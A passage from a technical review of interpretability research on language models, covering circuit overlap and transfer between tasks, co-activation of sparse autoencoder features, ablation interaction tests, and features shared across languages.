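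The circuits for "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" are nearly interchangeable. Finding the first step of a sum and finding the head word of a phrase both require working out which parts belong together, but the circuit for each task doesn't do well on the other. Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and grammar use largely separate circuits.

The evidence for separation is stronger in one direction. The arithmetic circuits are useless for verb agreement, but the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums in numerals, 40 per cent of the arithmetic circuit's own score. The agreement circuit could contain general-purpose connections that many tasks need.

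Circuit size also affects how well a circuit transfers between tasks. A circuit for spelling out "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating the result, scored 0.48 on sums in numerals. The researchers suspect that spelling needs fewer than the 2.5 per cent of connections in the circuit, and that some of the spare ones were useful for arithmetic. Transfer from spelling to arithmetic fell when they replaced the fixed size with the smallest circuit that had a faithfulness above 0.85 on its own task.

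### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Circuits can also differ greatly without any sign that the model works differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a single copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and has to produce the target.

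The researchers sorted words into four bands by how often they occurred in the models' training data. They matched the bands for word length and used only lower-case words. A fifth condition mixed words from all four bands, with common words appearing more often. For every model and condition, they drew three sets of words and searched for a circuit with each set, giving 75 circuits. Their search method removes a connection if replacing its activity with activity from an altered prompt barely changes the output.

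The circuits seemed to specialize by word frequency. Circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and in the four larger models the circuits for rarer words were larger. To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections found in all five conditions, then added those found in only one condition and measured the gain in accuracy.

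| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 points | 9.9 points |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 points | 28.2 points |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 points | 43.4 points |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 points | 48.5 points |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 points | 73.3 points |

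Connections that looked specific to rare words helped with common words almost as much. They were also unstable, since only 1 to 2 per cent of them turned up in all three searches for the same frequency band. On the largest model, two searches for one band produced circuits with a Jaccard index of only 0.385, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other's test prompts as on its own.

The strict core achieved 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. Adding connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70M parameters. The largest model seems to have several alternative routes for the same computation, and each search keeps different ones.

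Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activity between prompts from different bands, at the position where the model gives its answer. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the swapped activity at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

A test that never finds differences would give the same results, so the researchers ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer, depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and for recalling the memorized answer. In all six, the researchers' method found differences in both the structure and the function of the circuits.

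The results still leave room for some specialization. The transfer test could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It found a small advantage on the circuit's own band. The researchers attribute this to their way of replacing activity, because the advantage was no longer significant when they used average values instead. But in the three biggest models the advantage was larger with average values, at 5 to 7 points, so the lack of significance is not evidence that there was no advantage. The researchers also didn't test for specialization at particular token positions or among features inside a component. A smaller replication with subject–verb agreement again found different circuits that transferred broadly, but it didn't repeat all the tests.

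The study also found that accuracy in the largest model rose by 85 percentage points when the researchers kept every outgoing connection from any component in the strict core, instead of only the selected connections. Studies that transfer whole heads or blocks may therefore make a circuit look much more complete than it is.

### Transplanting activity between circular concepts

Swapping activity between tasks is a more demanding test than transferring a list, because the model has to be able to use activity from one task to do the other. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, tried this with concepts that form a cycle, such as weekdays, months and musical notes. The model had to move one or two steps forwards or backwards, for example from Wednesday to Friday. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven such tasks passed the researchers' checks. For each, they found a small set of MLP neurons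 at layer 20 that was enough to preserve most of that layer's contribution to the answer. The sets for different tasks had a median Jaccard index of 0.122.

To transfer from months to weekdays, they ran a weekday prompt and set the month neurons to zero. They then gave those neurons the activity they had on a month prompt, starting from a similar point in the cycle. If *M* is the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer, the share of the damage repaired is

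$$R = \frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{ablated}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If ablation reduces the lead from 5 to 3 and the transplanted activity raises it to 4.5, *R* is 0.75. *R* was 0.651 higher when the activity came from a prompt with the same shift, such as two steps forwards, than when it came from the same task with a different shift (95 per cent confidence interval 0.474 to 0.838, across 42 ordered pairs of tasks).

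Desai and Pendharkar take this to mean that circuits with few neurons in common can use each other's activity when their operations match. However, the transplant always goes into the source task's neurons, and the test includes only cases where removing those neurons affects the target task. The weekday task must therefore depend on at least some of the month neurons, even though most of them aren't on its list. The overlap is low partly because each list is kept as short as possible, much as different searches kept different connections in the copying task.

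The neurons may also represent the instruction "two steps forwards" without applying it. Activity that specifies the wrong shift would then do harm even if later layers apply the shift. Two other controls, one using a prompt with the same shift from the opposite side of the cycle and the other using random neurons, fit this reading. The reported averages imply that matched activity did better than these controls by only about 0.05 on average, so the starting point may have mattered little. A more detailed measure of the similarity between two circuits' operations did not predict how well their activity transferred. The study is good evidence that the tasks share information about the shift, but weaker evidence that they share the operation.

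Even so, overlap is neither sufficient nor necessary for circuits to do the same work. The inhibition heads were active in both the name and colour tasks but helped in only one, and the capitals circuit overlapped heavily with the category circuit but couldn't do the category task. By contrast, the copying circuits worked on each other's prompts even when they shared fewer than half their connections.

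### Sentences with a gap

A direction can be better to transfer than a list, because it specifies which information to change. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, looked for such a direction in Pythia models. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", so the usual place for an object is empty and the sentence can end there. Linguists call "who" the filler and the empty place the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler and needs an object, such as "him".

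The researchers trained a direction *a*, of length 1, that makes the model treat one kind of sentence like the other. If *b* is the activity on the sentence they want to change and *s* is the activity on the other sentence, the intervention produces

$$b' = b + (s \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

This replaces the part of *b* that lies along *a* and leaves everything else unchanged. With the right direction, "I know that the man liked" becomes more likely to end with a full stop.

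To test for a shared mechanism, the researchers trained the direction on some constructions and applied it to others. The full set included questions, relative clauses and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". If the model represents fillers in the same way across constructions, a direction trained without clefts should also work on clefts. In single-clause sentences, the direction did transfer to the constructions left out of training, and the effect was significantly stronger than on two control tasks at every position from the filler onwards.

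Success on constructions left out of the search also makes it less likely that the direction works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because such a pathway would have to work for sentences it wasn't fitted to.

The transfer was weaker when one set of sentences involved people ("who") and the other involved things ("what"). Directions trained on other constructions also had less effect on embedded questions and relative clauses. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked poorly in the middle of two-clause sentences, though their effect recovered by the final verb. Boguraev and colleagues used only English sentences built from templates. Their results support a partly shared mechanism for fillers and gaps rather than a single rule that applies equally everywhere.

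### Could the tasks share only an answer format?

A shared answer format can produce overlap and also make a transfer test succeed, even if the model reaches its answers in unrelated ways.

In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M that affected its preference between "yes" and "no" when the numbers of two symbols in a long string changed. When they removed the same heads while the model judged whether more reports supported one statement than another, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers. The heads might help compare amounts of evidence in both tasks, or they might simply affect the choice between "yes" and "no", since both tasks end in one of those words.

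Scoring only part of an answer can create a similar problem. In the arithmetic study, the first step of "6 + 2 * 5" is "2 * 5", but the main test scored only the first token, "2". On that test, the verb agreement circuit scored 54 per cent as high as the task's own circuit, even though it matches verbs to subjects, such as "are" to "keys". When Kisako and colleagues scored the complete answer instead, the agreement circuit and most other language circuits transferred less well.

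Another weakness of swapping the whole residual stream is that, late in the model, the stream at the answer position already contains the answer. The output will then follow the swapped activity however the model arrived at that answer. The swaps between frequency bands are therefore informative only if they happen before the model has worked out the answer.

A better test keeps the answer format fixed and changes the operation. The positive control for the copying task did this: both rules required a one-word answer, and the method still distinguished them. Desai and Pendharkar's wrong-shift activity came from the same task and the same kind of prompt, so a shared format can't explain why it repaired so much less.

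The sentence study also controlled for this with verbs such as "ran", which can end a sentence, and "liked", which needs an object. Sentences with these verbs continue with the same full stop or "him" as the filler-gap sentences, but they have no filler. A direction that only made a full stop more likely should have transferred to them too. The control is a fair test only at the verb, because the paired sentences don't differ in any relevant way before it. Transfer to the control sentences was significantly weaker at the verb too, so the direction seems to do more than make a full stop more likely.

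Researchers can also change the format while keeping the operation the same. Sums in numerals and sums in words require different answers ("5" and "five"), yet each circuit did nearly as well as the other on both tasks. A shared answer format can't explain this. But the spelling circuit also did fairly well on sums in numerals without calculating anything, so even transfer across formats doesn't show that the shared connections do the arithmetic.

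## Features active together on one input

Researchers also infer joint processing from two different features being active on the same input. For example, a "France" feature and a "capital cities" feature may both be active when a model completes "The capital of France is". The model may well combine them to reach "Paris", but both features could also be active if each affected the output separately or if neither affected it.

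### Measuring co-activation

Suppose we check two features, *i* and *j*, on 1,000 passages of text.

| | *j* active | *j* inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| *i* active | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| *i* inactive | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the features were independent, we would expect both to be active on only 5 passages (50 × 100 / 1,000). The conditional probability that *j* is active when *i* is active is 40/50, or 0.80. In the other direction it is 40/100, or 0.40. The phi coefficient combines all four counts into one symmetrical number:

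$$\phi = \frac{n_{11}\,n_{00} - n_{10}\,n_{01}}{\sqrt{n_{1\bullet}\,n_{0\bullet}\,n_{\bullet 1}\,n_{\bullet 0}}} = \frac{40 \times 890 - 10 \times 60}{\sqrt{50 \times 950 \times 100 \times 900}} \approx 0.54$$

The numerator uses the four cells of the table, and the denominator uses the row and column totals. Phi is 0 for independent features, 1 for features that are always active together, and negative for features that tend to exclude each other. It equals the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two lists of ones and zeros. Researchers can also correlate activation strengths.

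Conditional probability is easy to misread when one feature is dense. If *j* were active on 80 per cent of all passages, it would be active on about 80 per cent of those with *i* even if the two were independent, and phi would be about zero. Phi is limited by how often each feature is active. In the table, *j* is active twice as often as *i*, so phi could not exceed 0.69 even if *j* were active every time *i* was.

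The result also depends on what counts as one input. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, counted two features of Gemma 2 2B as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. Two features can meet this condition without ever being active on the same token.

### Co-activation without interaction

A shared cause in the text is often enough to explain why features are active together. When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups by co-occurrence, one group was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. A feature for semicolons and a feature for variable names will often be active in the same block of text because programs contain both.

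Suppose that 10 per cent of passages are code, and that two features are each active on 80 per cent of the code passages, independently of each other, and never on other text. Phi is 0.78 over all passages but zero within the code passages. Measuring co-activation separately for each type of text would reveal this difference, if the researcher knows which types matter.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, use a more general correction. They fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to the whole pattern of active and inactive features:

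$$\log p(s) = c + \sum_i h_i\, s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i\, s_j$$

Here *s_i* is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it is not, *c* is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, *h_i* accounts for how often feature *i* is active overall, and *J_ij* measures the link between features *i* and *j* that remains after accounting for all the others. Accounting for the others removes links that run through a third feature, but not links produced by a common cause that no feature in the dictionary represents, and even a large *J_ij* is a statistical association.

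Two features that are active together may also be fragments of one concept that the dictionary has split. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) lists five features for coffee in a single SAE, and several of them could be active on a sentence about espresso without any interaction between separate concepts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, describes fragments that add almost the same direction to the reconstruction but in different contexts, so they would rarely be active together.

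SAE training can also create or hide co-activation. *Broken Latents* tested this on artificial data with known features. In one experiment, feature C was present whenever A or B was, and the SAE was too small to represent every feature. Its features for A and B each included part of C, so both were weakly active when C occurred alone. A researcher who counted every activation above zero would see A and B active together on inputs that contained neither. In another experiment, an SAE with more features than it needed learned an extra feature for the combination of two independent ones. When both were present, only the combined feature was active, so the SAE's output did not show the co-activation.

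The problem is worst for features that often activate together, which are the ones researchers studying co-activation care about most. In experiments on synthetic data, *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) found that its training method recovered the true features only when their co-occurrence stayed below a threshold.

### Days on a circle

Some co-active features are parts of a single representation that needs more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, a location feature splits into those two coordinates. A dog-breed feature also splits, because each dog has only one breed.

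Days of the week arranged in a circle do not split in either way. If α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, the position of a day is

$$\big(\cos(2\pi\alpha/7),\; \sin(2\pi\alpha/7)\big)$$

Locating most days on the circle takes both coordinates, and each limits the values the other can take. If an SAE represented the circle with a few directions, it would often have to activate more than one at a time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues argue that it will probably learn many features instead, pointing towards different parts of the circle. They searched for groups of such features by clustering those with similar directions, and found circles for days, months and years in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

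Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers moved the starting day or month to another point on its circle and set the rest of the activity at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activity. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having the circles is not enough to do the task.

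Mistral represents "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday on a circle of weekdays. If an SAE has one feature for each of those days, both might be active on that phrase. Together they would specify a position on the circle, without any interaction between separate concepts. Bhalla and colleagues found a similar arrangement in how Llama 3.1 8B represents years, where some features respond to the last digit and others carry information about the decade.

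Parts of one representation can also exclude each other, as features for Monday and Thursday usually would. Bhalla and colleagues therefore treat strongly negative links, as well as positive ones, as signs that features belong together. They compared five measures on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising links and conditional probability separated the groups most clearly. Correlation of activation strengths failed, as did similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used. The test is small, but it shows that the choice of measure can determine which features seem to belong together.

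### Functional and effective connectivity

Brain imaging researchers distinguish functional connectivity, a statistical dependence between the activity of two regions, from effective connectivity, the causal influence of one region on another. *Functional and effective connectivity in neuroimaging* (Friston, 1994) brought the two concepts together.

Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) explain in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* that evidence of functional connectivity lets researchers reject the hypothesis that two brain regions are independent, "without any commitment to how that connection was caused". To infer effective connectivity, researchers need an explicit model of which regions influence which. They usually compare several such models, so the conclusion depends on whether they included a good one.

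Timing can suggest that one region influences another, but cannot establish it. In Granger causality analysis, region X "Granger causes" region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past provides. Friston, Moran and Seth still class this as functional connectivity, because it establishes only a statistical dependence between measured responses. A third region that drives both X and Y with different delays could produce the same result. In an anaesthesia study that Friston, Moran and Seth describe, this measure of coupling between two parts of the cingulate cortex rose as people lost consciousness. A later study found that causal models with an unmeasured source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, did better than models limited to the recorded cortical areas. Some of the apparent coupling between the cortical areas may therefore have come from this unmeasured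 source.

Co-activation of features is a form of functional connectivity, but in a language model a researcher can also measure influence directly, by ablating feature *i* and checking whether the activation of feature *j* in a later layer changes. The direction of influence is known in advance, because later layers can't affect earlier ones within a single pass through the model. Two features at the same layer can't influence each other in that pass, but later layers may combine them. Detecting this requires measuring their joint effect on the output.

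### Removing one feature, the other and both

The standard test has four conditions: the intact model, the model without *i*, the model without *j*, and the model without either. If *L* is the loss in performance compared with the intact model, the interaction is

$$I = L_{ij} - (L_i + L_j)$$

Suppose that removing *i* costs 20 points and removing *j* costs 15. The loss from removing both can then support different explanations.

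| Loss without both | Interaction | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | The features contribute separately |
| 20 | −15 | One feature works through the other |
| 60 | +25 | Each feature backs up the other |

In the middle case, *j* might pass on most of what *i* contributes. Once *i* is removed, *j* has nothing left to pass on, so removing *j* as well adds no further loss. A loss of 20 could also occur if a later step requires both features and fails when either is missing. Measuring how much *j* changes when *i* is removed can help distinguish these explanations.

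In the last case, each feature can partly compensate for the loss of the other, so removing only one understates how much the model relies on the pair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, in the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The study removed eleven attention heads, some of which copy the name and others of which act as backups. In the intact model, the right name's lead in score was 2.57. Removing all eleven heads together lowered that lead by 1.30, while the effects of removing each head alone added up to 0.67. For a random set of eleven heads, the joint effect was close to the sum of the individual effects.

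The test should use inputs on which both features are active. If *i* is active only on questions about France and *j* only on questions about Japan, the losses from ablating each will add up over a mixed set of questions, but this doesn't show what happens when both are active together. The usual problems with ablation also apply, including unnatural activation values and compensation by other parts of the model.

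Features active on the same word can interact positively or negatively. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) examined an early feature in Llama-3.2-1B for words that begin with "J". This feature interacted positively (+0.156) with a later feature for given names, which suggests that it helps the model recognise names such as "Jacob". It interacted negatively (−0.375) with another early feature that responds specifically to "Jacob", apparently because the two provide overlapping evidence. Co-activation on "Jacob" would not have distinguished these relationships.

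The word "redundancy" can be ambiguous here. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), a study of a biological model, uses it for cases where removing two features together has less effect than the sum of removing each alone. Two features that back each other up are also redundant in the everyday sense, but removing both has more effect than that sum. Reporting the loss from removing each feature alone and from removing both avoids the ambiguity.

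Researchers can't test every pair of features for interactions, since a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. Co-activation is a sensible way to choose which pairs to test. Interactions seem common enough to justify the effort. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) found that adding pairwise terms to a model of single-feature effects improved its ranking of new feature combinations in all 18 settings.

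### The scale of measurement

Whether the effects of removing two features add up depends on how we measure them. Suppose the model chooses between two answers, and removing either feature alone lowers the right answer's score lead by 2. Removing both lowers it by 4, so on this scale the features contribute separately. The table shows the same effects on other scales, for one prompt where the lead starts at 3 and another where it starts at 1.

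| Starting lead | Measure | Without *i* | Without *j* | Without both | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Score | 2 | 2 | 4 | Separate contributions |
| 3 | Probability (points) | 22 | 22 | 68 | Each backs up the other |
| 3 | Accuracy (points) | 0 | 0 | 100 | Each backs up the other |
| 1 | Score | 2 | 2 | 4 | Separate contributions |
| 1 | Probability (points) | 46 | 46 | 68 | One works through the other |
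| 1 | Accuracy (points) | 100 | 100 | 100 | One works through the other |

The features are the same in each row. The model gives the right answer as long as its lead is above zero, so with a lead of 3 it can lose one feature but not both. With a lead of 1, losing either feature makes the answer wrong, and losing both can't lower accuracy any further.

*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names. When the right answer was the name a feature responds to, removing that feature reduced the name's lead by 0.67 on average. But the model still answered 98 per cent of prompts correctly with fifteen such features removed at once, so someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the features hardly matter.

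Scores are usually the best scale to start with. The parts of a transformer add their outputs to the residual stream, so separate contributions to a score should roughly add up, though not exactly, because the model rescales the stream before computing the scores. Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. If removing *j* lowers the right answer's score when *i* is present but raises it when *i* is absent, converting the scores to probabilities in this two-answer example can't remove the interaction.

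### Countries, capitals and currencies

Perhaps the strongest case for co-activation comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They used co-activation to find groups of features for concepts, such as China, and for relations, such as "capital city of". They then changed the groups' activity and checked whether the model's answers changed as predicted.

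Most of the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at each layer. The prompts gave three examples and then a question, as in "The capital city of Peru is Lima", two more capitals, and "The capital city of China is". For each prompt, Deng and colleagues built the groups as follows:

1. At every token and layer, they took the five most active features.
2. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9.
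3. They discarded features that are active on more than 1 per cent of tokens in ordinary text.
4. They treated each connected set of the remaining features as one component.

Typically, only two or three components had a large effect on the output when ablated one at a time. Removing the China component from the question about China's capital made "Madrid", "Warsaw" and "Rome" the most likely answers, so the model still seemed to be selecting a capital. Removing the capital component instead made "the" and "China" more likely.

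To steer the model, the researchers ablated the component for a country or relation in the question and amplified the component for a different one. They used a new question format without examples. When the question asked for China's language, replacing China with Nigeria produced "English". When they replaced both the country and the relation in a question about China's currency, the model gave "Abuja", Nigeria's capital, a probability of 70 per cent. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the researchers predicted.

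| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming 8 verbs, e.g. into the past tense | 48% | 23% | 19% |

For countries, replacing both worked about as often as we would expect if each replacement succeeded independently of the other (0.96 × 0.93, or 89 per cent). This fits the idea that the model represents the country and the relation separately and combines them to answer. The results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93, 97 and 92 per cent.

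The components for countries were also fairly specific. Removing them left accuracy at 100 per cent on questions about other countries and facts, and at 93 per cent on translation. Removing the verb components reduced accuracy to between 63 and 73 per cent on all three tasks. Replacing only the relation almost never switched the model to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Steering towards the verb "sink" sometimes produced "sought" or "slid", which suggests its component may partly represent words beginning with "s".

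These success rates are close to a best case, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that worked best for each task. Replacing a country succeeded 96 per cent of the time at a strength of 0.10, 54 per cent at 0.20 and 22 per cent at 0.25. The method also did much worse with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce what an MLP computes. Replacing the language of a translation with them worked only 27 per cent of the time.

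### What the correlations contributed

The researchers used co-activation on very few prompts to find candidate groups of features. Co-activation also showed that the groups recur, since the main China components from the capital and currency prompts were identical. The evidence that the model uses these groups comes entirely from ablation and amplification, which also helped the researchers select the components. For countries, they ablated the candidates and kept those whose removal changed the answers in the most interpretable way. For words and verbs, they combined several components, again guided by their effects.

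A correlation above 0.9 is limited evidence of shared computation when a prompt has only a few dozen tokens. Any two features that are active only on a single token, such as "China", have a correlation of exactly 1, even if they play different roles in the computation. Adjacent layers also share most of the residual stream, so linked features may represent the same information about China, which each layer's SAE detects separately.

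Deng and colleagues compared their components with the single feature whose removal had the largest effect for each country or relation. For countries, the single features achieved 83 per cent for concepts, 83 per cent for relations and 75 per cent for both, and the full components achieved 10 to 15 percentage points more. The researchers take this as evidence that the model spreads each concept over a population of features. But a component also changes more than one feature. Comparing components with equally large groups of influential but uncorrelated features would show whether the correlations themselves add anything.

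The experiments also don't show how the features within a component work together. Steering the whole group of China features could succeed whether they contribute separately, pass information from one layer to the next, or serve as backups for each other. Ablating the features one at a time and in pairs, and measuring the change in the answer's score, would help distinguish these possibilities.

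## Features shared between languages

The best-known claim based on overlapping features is that language models process different languages through shared concepts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told general readers that features shared by English, French and Chinese indicate "a degree of conceptual universality". Its researchers had measured overlap and run interventions, and the two kinds of evidence support different parts of the claim.

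### Overlap between translations

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. They used a type of transcoder that replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features. To measure overlap, they collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and listed every feature active anywhere in each version. They then calculated the Jaccard index for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer. As a baseline, they made the same comparison between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

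Pairs of unrelated paragraphs are a much better baseline than random lists of features because, like translations, they share dense features and features for punctuation or position in the text. If translations overlap more than unrelated paragraphs do, the extra overlap must come from something specific to the translated pair.

Most features in the first and last layers were specific to one language, while the languages shared many more features in the middle layers. Haiku's features overlapped more than those of a smaller model, especially for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. Those pairs are the most informative because Chinese shares few written words with English or French. An English and a French paragraph about Paris both contain the word "Paris", so a feature that detects that word would be active in both even if the model shared no concepts between the languages.

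Counting features that are active anywhere in a text also makes the measured overlap depend on the text's length. Suppose many features are each active on a random 1 per cent of tokens. For these features, two unrelated texts would have a Jaccard index of about 0.10 if each were 20 tokens long, and about 0.76 if each were 200 tokens long.

Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the overlap between translations rises with length. To see whether stray activations were responsible, they compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, and then the last sentences, which are about as long. The last sentences overlapped more than the first, while in unrelated paragraphs the first sentences overlapped more. Stray activations would not produce this pattern, so Jermyn and Gurnee think the model builds a fuller representation of the content as it reads. They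 present the result as preliminary, and it doesn't show how much of the original rise came from length alone.

Overlapping activations are good evidence that the same features are active in different languages, and some evidence that those features represent the same content in each. They don't show that the model uses the features.

### One question in three languages

To find evidence that Haiku uses shared features, Lindsey and colleagues studied how it gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They traced which features influenced the answer and sorted them into those representing the operation (finding an antonym), the concept ("small") and the language. Then they replaced each group in turn.

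| Group | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Concept | "Hot" features from an English prompt | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Features for a different language | An antonym of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps tested transfer, and the features found in English also worked in French and Chinese. These results support the premises of identity and use for this question. They are also some evidence of a shared operation, since later steps in each language could use the same "synonym" features to find a suitable word.

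However, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their normal activation. The swap began to work at about four times normal in all three languages, which suggests a common mechanism, but activations this strong could also affect the output through pathways the model doesn't normally use. The antonym features seem to act on the answer by changing where attention heads attend. The tracing method can't follow this, so the researchers understand this step least, even though it comes closest to a shared operation. They also chose their examples from successful cases, and say the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try.

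Lindsey and colleagues report in a footnote that, of the 27 features in the groups they call multilingual, 20 (74 per cent) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37 per cent) were among the influential features for all three. Counting only active features therefore gives a figure for sharing that is twice as high, though part of the difference may come from the cut-off for influence, since a feature that just misses it in one language no longer counts as shared.

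In Haiku, the shared features for "large" have stronger direct effects on English words than on French or Chinese ones, which depend more on additional language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues describe English as the default output. But shared features don't seem to require a dominant language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found that models trained on different mixtures of languages formed shared representations even when no language dominated.

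### Grammatical features in 23 languages

*Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that languages share for grammatical concepts such as number, gender and tense. It covers 23 languages and two models: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for those 23 languages.

Researchers trained a probe for each concept and language to detect the concept from the model's activity at the middle layer. They then estimated how much each SAE feature influenced the probe's output and kept the top 32. The lists for two languages shared up to about 21 features, a Jaccard index of 50 per cent. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages studied that mark grammatical gender.

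Chance can't explain this much overlap, since two random lists of 32 from a dictionary of more than 20,000 features would rarely share even one. Different concepts, a more useful comparison, shared 13.9 per cent of their multilingual features on average. Masculine gender and singular number shared 40.6 per cent, perhaps because many languages mark them with the same word ending. So some of the features that languages share for gender may respond to a combination of gender and number.

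The SAEs might also inflate the overlap. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text, so the SAEs may have learned fewer features specific to the other languages, although the researchers did check that they could reconstruct activity in those languages.

In Llama 3, removing every feature listed for at least two languages reduced the probes' accuracy to 61 per cent, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most multilingual quarter of them reduced it to 64 per cent. But the researchers ranked features partly by the strength of their effect, so this quarter should matter more even if the number of languages made no difference. More importantly, the probes are not part of the model, so the ablations show that the features carry grammatical information in many languages, but not that the model uses it.

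Brinkmann and colleagues tested separately whether the model uses these features, by setting them to new values while it translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They report that they could change the number, gender or tense of the output with few side effects. This supports the premise that the model uses the features, although some of the values they set were much higher or lower than the model normally produces. Nguyen and colleagues' results show why such a test is necessary. Of the 22 translation features that passed their search criteria, only one had robust causal effects.

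### Agreement circuits in 29 languages

If languages share a mechanism for a grammatical task, the sharing should depend on whether each language requires that task. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) tested this with verb agreement in six models from five model families. Of the 29 languages studied, 24 change the verb to match the subject in all the cases tested. Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish do not change it, and English does so only in the third person singular ("she speaks").

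Each prompt was "Conjugation of the verb ... in present tense", followed by a pronoun and the start of the verb. In Spanish, for example, "yo" (I) takes *escondo* (hide) and "tú" (you) takes *escondes*. The researchers ran the model with one pronoun, replaced the output of a single attention head with its output for the other pronoun, and measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards the other ending. Repeating this for every head showed which heads matter for agreement in each language.

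Among the languages that mark agreement, the maps had an average correlation of 0.59, with averages from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which pronouns the researchers compared. In one BLOOM model, similarity tended to increase over training, which suggests that the models learn to share these heads across languages.

To include the other languages, Gidi and colleagues used a second measure, the change in the score of the correct ending alone. By this measure, languages that mark agreement were much more similar to each other than to languages that don't. In all six models, English became more similar to the agreement-marking languages in the third person singular. The researchers conclude that languages share circuitry when they require the same grammatical operation.

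Noise could produce the same pattern. The Swedish verb *talar* (speak) is the same for "I" and "he", so changing the pronoun doesn't change the correct answer. Swapping a head's output may then have only small, irregular effects, and noisy maps correlate weakly even if the underlying mechanisms are identical. Languages that don't mark agreement were also fairly dissimilar to one another, which fits this explanation. The researchers could test it by making two maps for each language from different prompts and measuring how similar they are.

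The replacements are direct evidence that the models use many of the same heads in different languages, but the evidence that these heads do the same work is weaker. The researchers ignored the sign of each effect when they compared maps, so a head that helps in one language and hurts in another would count towards the maps' similarity. They also found an average similarity of 0.93 in how shared heads divide their attention between the pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else, but most of the attention goes to "everything else" in every language. Even the average profiles for languages with and without agreement, which the paper treats as clearly different, have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

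### Directions that transfer between languages

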